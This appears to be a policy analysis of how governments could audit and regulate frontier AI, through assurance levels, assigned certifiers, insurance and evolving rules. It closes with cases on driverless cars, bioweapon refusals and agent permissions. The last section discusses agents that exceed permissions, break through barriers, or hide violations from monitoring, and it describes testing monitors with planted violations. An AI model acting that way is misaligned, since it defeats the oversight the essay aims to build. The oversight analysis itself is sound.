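Direct involvement takes a lot of people. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public staff working on audits in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices, but fewer than 30 for radio devices. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds for advanced AI, with up to a dozen auditors investigating a single threat. They call these figures rough, understandably, since adjusting for the size of the American AI industry in 2024 turns a count of 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity into 1,250 to 2,000.

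### How much an auditor gets to see

Two auditors can approve the same company after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Main access | Time and estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of the model through an outside user's interface, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, and gaps between the documents and actual practice |
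| AAL-2 | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety and governance records, and interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | The internals of every model, training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties, or monitoring tools that someone has compromised |
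| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice and more than one independent team | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels measure how confident the auditor is in its findings rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

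Access matters because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer usually runs many versions of a model, including internal ones with more permissions and fewer filters than the public product. An audit of the public chatbot might find nothing wrong while staff use a riskier version. The company might also change a filter or add a tool a week after the auditor leaves. At AAL-2 the auditor confirms that the tested model is the one in use, and at AAL-3 monitoring continues after the first report.

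In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organizations that test AI models and could gain business from such a rule. That is a reason to be cautious about their recommendation, but hardly about their list of what each level misses. If a law requires an audit without specifying a level, a developer can comply with a three-week test instead of a year of inspection.

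### Assigned certifiers and a common fund

AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Most current proposals don't require this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers.

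A government could instead set the safety standards, collect money from developers and have a fund choose and pay the certifiers. In Gujarat, the combination of random assignment, central payment and back-checks removed most of the false reports. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund for AI. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million when the paper was written. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and replace each company's assessor after a set period.

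At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy a company about ten audits at AAL-2, so money shouldn't be the main constraint. A shortage of competent people would probably limit auditing more.

Critics can fairly say that a fund moves the conflict of interest instead of removing it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If the fund depends on voluntary contributions, the people running it have a reason not to appoint assessors its contributors dislike. Koivula and Tlaie would answer that an independent nonprofit should run the fund, with representatives of civil society involved. A compulsory levy would be a better answer, because a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report.

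Assignment is harder when only two or three groups can do the work. Any competent auditor can inspect a textile plant, but AI systems need tests in unrelated fields, and a specialist in software security may know nothing about viruses. The fund would have to choose among qualified groups and perhaps keep each one in place for several years so that the group can learn a developer's systems. A random choice among only three groups still keeps the developer from picking the most lenient. But someone in government would have to repeat some of the tests, since an assigned certifier with a guaranteed fee can be lazy without fear of losing a client.

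### Public examination first, certifiers later

ARI's framework starts with direct examination by the government and brings in private certifiers only if they prove capable. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, as Illinois already requires, but the safety framework would have to meet minimum federal standards.

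ARI separates two judgments that other proposals tend to combine. One is whether a developer follows its own framework, which private certifiers could eventually help to judge. The other is whether the framework is good enough, which ARI would never delegate. The work would then shift in three phases:

| Phase | Who checks that a developer follows its framework |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
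| Two | The government, plus a certifier that the developer selects |
| Three | A certifier that the developer selects, plus another that the government assigns |

The shift would happen separately for each kind of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, once an official formally confirmed that there were enough accredited certifiers. Even in the third phase, the government would do some of the examinations for each kind of risk so that its staff kept their skills. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, certifiers would rotate, and no certifier could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from one developer. Only the government could impose penalties. In an emergency it could halt a release or even development, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

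If two examiners each notice 60 percent of serious breaches and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will notice 84 percent. But if they use the same methods, they may miss the same breaches, and the combined figure could stay near 60 percent. In either case, the regulator can use a large difference between their reports to decide where to look, and ARI would have such a difference trigger a review.

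The plan depends on a government team that doesn't yet exist. If officials can't recruit people who understand frontier models, federal approval in the first phase will mean little. If they can, it isn't obvious why they should hand the work over to third parties. ARI replies that it would give the government special hiring and pay powers. It expects the agency to run short of capacity rather than expertise, because more developers, models and kinds of risk will eventually require more examinations than one agency can do.

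That is a reasonable forecast, but with six developers it may take a long time to come true. The safeguards for certifiers also fit a small market badly. If a certifier can earn no more than 25 percent of its revenue from one developer, it needs at least four clients. If six developers each hire one certifier for biological risk, and the certifiers do no other work, the market can support only one certifier. In the third phase, with two certifiers per developer, it can support three. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which would keep more certifiers in business by letting each depend more on a single client. The framework's best feature is probably that it doesn't depend on the later phases happening.

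ARI's promise that standards will never fall below a level already set raises a harder problem. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, as long as the public's margin of safety stayed the same. But the regulator would have to measure that margin to know whether it had stayed the same, and nobody can do that for most catastrophic risks.

### Insurance that puts the insurer's money at risk

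A government could also require developers to carry liability insurance for large disasters. The insurer would examine a developer before agreeing to cover it and charge more for riskier behavior. Like a steam boiler insurer, it would have to pay if it misjudged the risk.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes a detailed case for insurers as private regulators. Trout works for a company that arranges AI insurance, although he finished the research before he joined. He cites nuclear insurers in the 1970s, who put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years and turned out to be much closer than an earlier government report, which had put it at 1 in 20,000. This is encouraging evidence that insurers can price risk with little data, but it is a single example chosen with hindsight.

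Insurers may be unable to see what they are insuring. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't tell which models their customers run or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature but never developed a good way to verify such controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports, citing the Financial Times, that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents.

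Trout replies that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. Cyber insurers have also begun scanning their customers' defenses continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. Even crude premiums, based on a company's size and activity, would make the company pay something for taking more risk.

These replies work better for moderate losses than for catastrophes. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage and the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer stands to lose only 1 percent of the total. Catastrophe bonds could raise the limit, though not remove it, by adding investors' capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests making these bonds a condition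 of a developer's license. The investors' money would sit in a separate account and pay out after a defined disaster.

An insurer's stake also depends on what a court would make the developer pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that victims must currently prove that a developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, so an insurer may save more by hiring good lawyers than by making models safer. Trout concedes that cyber insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He suggests making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless.

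Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. AI companies would insure one another, which would give them a reason to inspect one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) predicts that something similar would happen if the law made developers share the cost of one another's disasters, and notes that large American law firms already insure one another despite competing for clients. But six AI companies would have to reveal their secrets to competitors, and one very large claim could bankrupt all of them. Trout (2024) earlier proposed a compulsory government program, in which developers would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. This would not require a willing insurer, but the fee would depend largely on compute, which is only weakly linked to harm.

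Insurance seems best suited to losses that are large but payable, such as those caused when an AI agent deletes a customer's records. For pandemics, its main use may be to give someone with money at stake a reason to ask difficult questions.

### Broad duties that become specific

Any of these arrangements can begin with a vague target and make it more precise later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI. A law would start with a broad duty, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers carried it out, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As people learned which precautions worked, the regulator would write them into specific rules.

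Schuett and colleagues would decide how specific to make each requirement separately. A regulator should be more willing to write a detailed rule when people understand the risk, know what behavior reduces it and need legal certainty. Some requirements can be specific from the start, such as what information developers must report about a model. Others, such as preventing criminals from misusing a model, should stay general for now.

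American nuclear regulation went in the other direction. Regulators began with detailed rules and moved toward broader requirements from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry, which is not true of AI.

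The plan looks risky given two of their own assumptions, that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators know less than developers. A broad duty leaves developers to decide how to comply, and a developer that benefits from vagueness has little reason to help officials develop a precise test. A regulator that has accepted a weak safety plan for three years will also find it awkward to call that plan illegal.

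Schuett and colleagues answer that judging a company's precautions is much easier than designing them, so even an agency with modest expertise can reject a bad plan. USDA inspectors have had trouble with meat plants' hazard plans, which suggests that this is optimistic. A legislature could give the process some legal force by copying the Clean Air Act, which makes the EPA replace a design standard with a performance standard once one becomes feasible. For example, a law might initially require safeguards that withstand "expert attack". If several independent teams then tested the same models and got similar results, the regulator would have a year to set a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand such an attack, even if developers objected.

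### Choosing for driverless-car crashes

Direct enforcement of a performance standard suits driverless cars because the rate of injury crashes is a clear target. The federal road safety agency knows a lot about crashes, even if it knows less about AI. A bad software update could affect a whole fleet at once, but the agency could order the cars off the road before most of the harm occurred.

New companies are hard to judge on performance because they have no record. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, who have about 3.77 such crashes per million miles. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a 59 percent chance of driving that far without one. Until then, somebody has to judge the company by other means, and a certifier could run track tests and review its safety plan. It would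 be better to assign the certifier than to let the company choose, since a startup that needs approval to survive will look for a lenient one.

Insurance would help too. Insurers can learn quickly from claims. Trout recounts that after the Second World War, American car insurers paid for crashworthiness ratings and lobbied for airbag mandates.

Reasonable regulators would disagree most about where to set the limit. One might set it at the human average, because any fleet that replaces human drivers and beats that average reduces injuries. Another might follow the Clean Air Act and base it on the best system already demonstrated. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a limit based on its record would exclude a newcomer with 1.5, even though the newcomer would be 60 percent safer than human drivers. The stricter limit makes sense if the newcomer would mostly take passengers from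 Waymo, and the looser one if it would mostly replace human drivers.

### Choosing for requests for help with weapons

Suppose the target is that a chatbot should refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. The possible harm is severe and irreversible, only a few companies make the most capable models, and the test questions themselves may be dangerous. All three favor testing by a public body, or by experts it appoints and clears. The public body's lack of expertise is a reason against this, so it would probably have to borrow biologists and security researchers from outside.

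The regulator could divide the work by type of test. Private certifiers could run a routine refusal test every month, using questions the developer hasn't seen, and the regulator could publish a minimum score. A public team would then try to defeat the safeguards before release. The team would need access at about AAL-2 to examine the model with its protections removed and confirm that the tested version was the one on sale. It should also test agents built on the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model that refuses harmful requests in one chat may still enable harm in another, or when it works as an agent using a series of tools.

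A passing score would be required for release but would not prove safety. For the attack test, the law might start with a general duty and later add a minimum number of expert hours.

Regulators who agree on all of this could still disagree about false refusals. Suppose a chatbot gets a million biology questions a day, ten of them from would-be attackers.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
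| Share of dangerous questions blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Share of legitimate questions blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Dangerous questions answered | 1 a day | 1 every ten days |
| Legitimate questions refused | About 1,000 a day | About 10,000 a day |

A regulator who thinks one answer could lead to a pandemic will choose the stricter filter. Another may doubt that a single answer helps much and worry about the 10,000 students and vaccine researchers the stricter filter would affect. They might compromise by letting verified laboratories use a version with a looser filter, though someone would have to verify them.

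They might also disagree about what should follow a successful attack. Refusing release until nobody can break the safeguards could amount to a permanent ban. Allowing release but requiring the developer to repair each weakness within days would leave some risk. That requirement is useless once the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers.

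### Choosing for an agent's authorized scope

An AI agent that exceeds its permissions might read the wrong file or break into another company's network. Only a few developers make the underlying models, but thousands of businesses may use the agents, each with its own view of what an agent should be allowed to do. No single regulator could write all those permissions or inspect every business.

A design standard is the best starting point for ordinary business users. It could require explicit permissions, technical barriers that stop an agent from reaching anything outside those permissions, and logs that the agent can't alter. Private certifiers could check these controls much as they check security now, and officials could repeat a sample of the checks. Insurance would cover most of the losses agents cause, which a business can usually estimate.

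A frontier developer needs closer supervision because its most capable agents may be running internally before anyone outside knows they exist. Supervisors need access closer to AAL-3, with continuous monitoring and authority to inspect every system. Since that level may not be ready yet, a public team stationed at the developer would have to rely on logs, interviews and surprise tests instead.

Since a fine for each reported violation would discourage monitoring, the regulator could test the monitoring instead. Suppose inspectors secretly plant 50 violations in an agent's logs and the developer's monitoring finds 45. If it also reports 45 real violations, the true number is probably around 50. A second developer reports 30 real violations but finds only 15 of the 50 planted ones, which suggests that the true number is near 100 and that its agents behave worse than the first developer's.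 The regulator could penalize poor monitoring and concealment, and require repairs when a developer honestly reports violations. The estimates would be too low if real violations are harder to find than planted ones, which might happen if agents try to hide them.

The main disagreement would be over when a developer must stop using an agent. One regulator might suspend any agent that deliberately breaks through a barrier, even if it does no damage, because the same behavior could be disastrous with more access. Another might let the agent keep running under tighter limits, on the grounds that developers learn about such behavior mostly by watching it, and that automatic suspension would discourage their staff from reporting it. The choice depends largely on how much the regulator trusts the remaining barriers, which inspectors can at least test.
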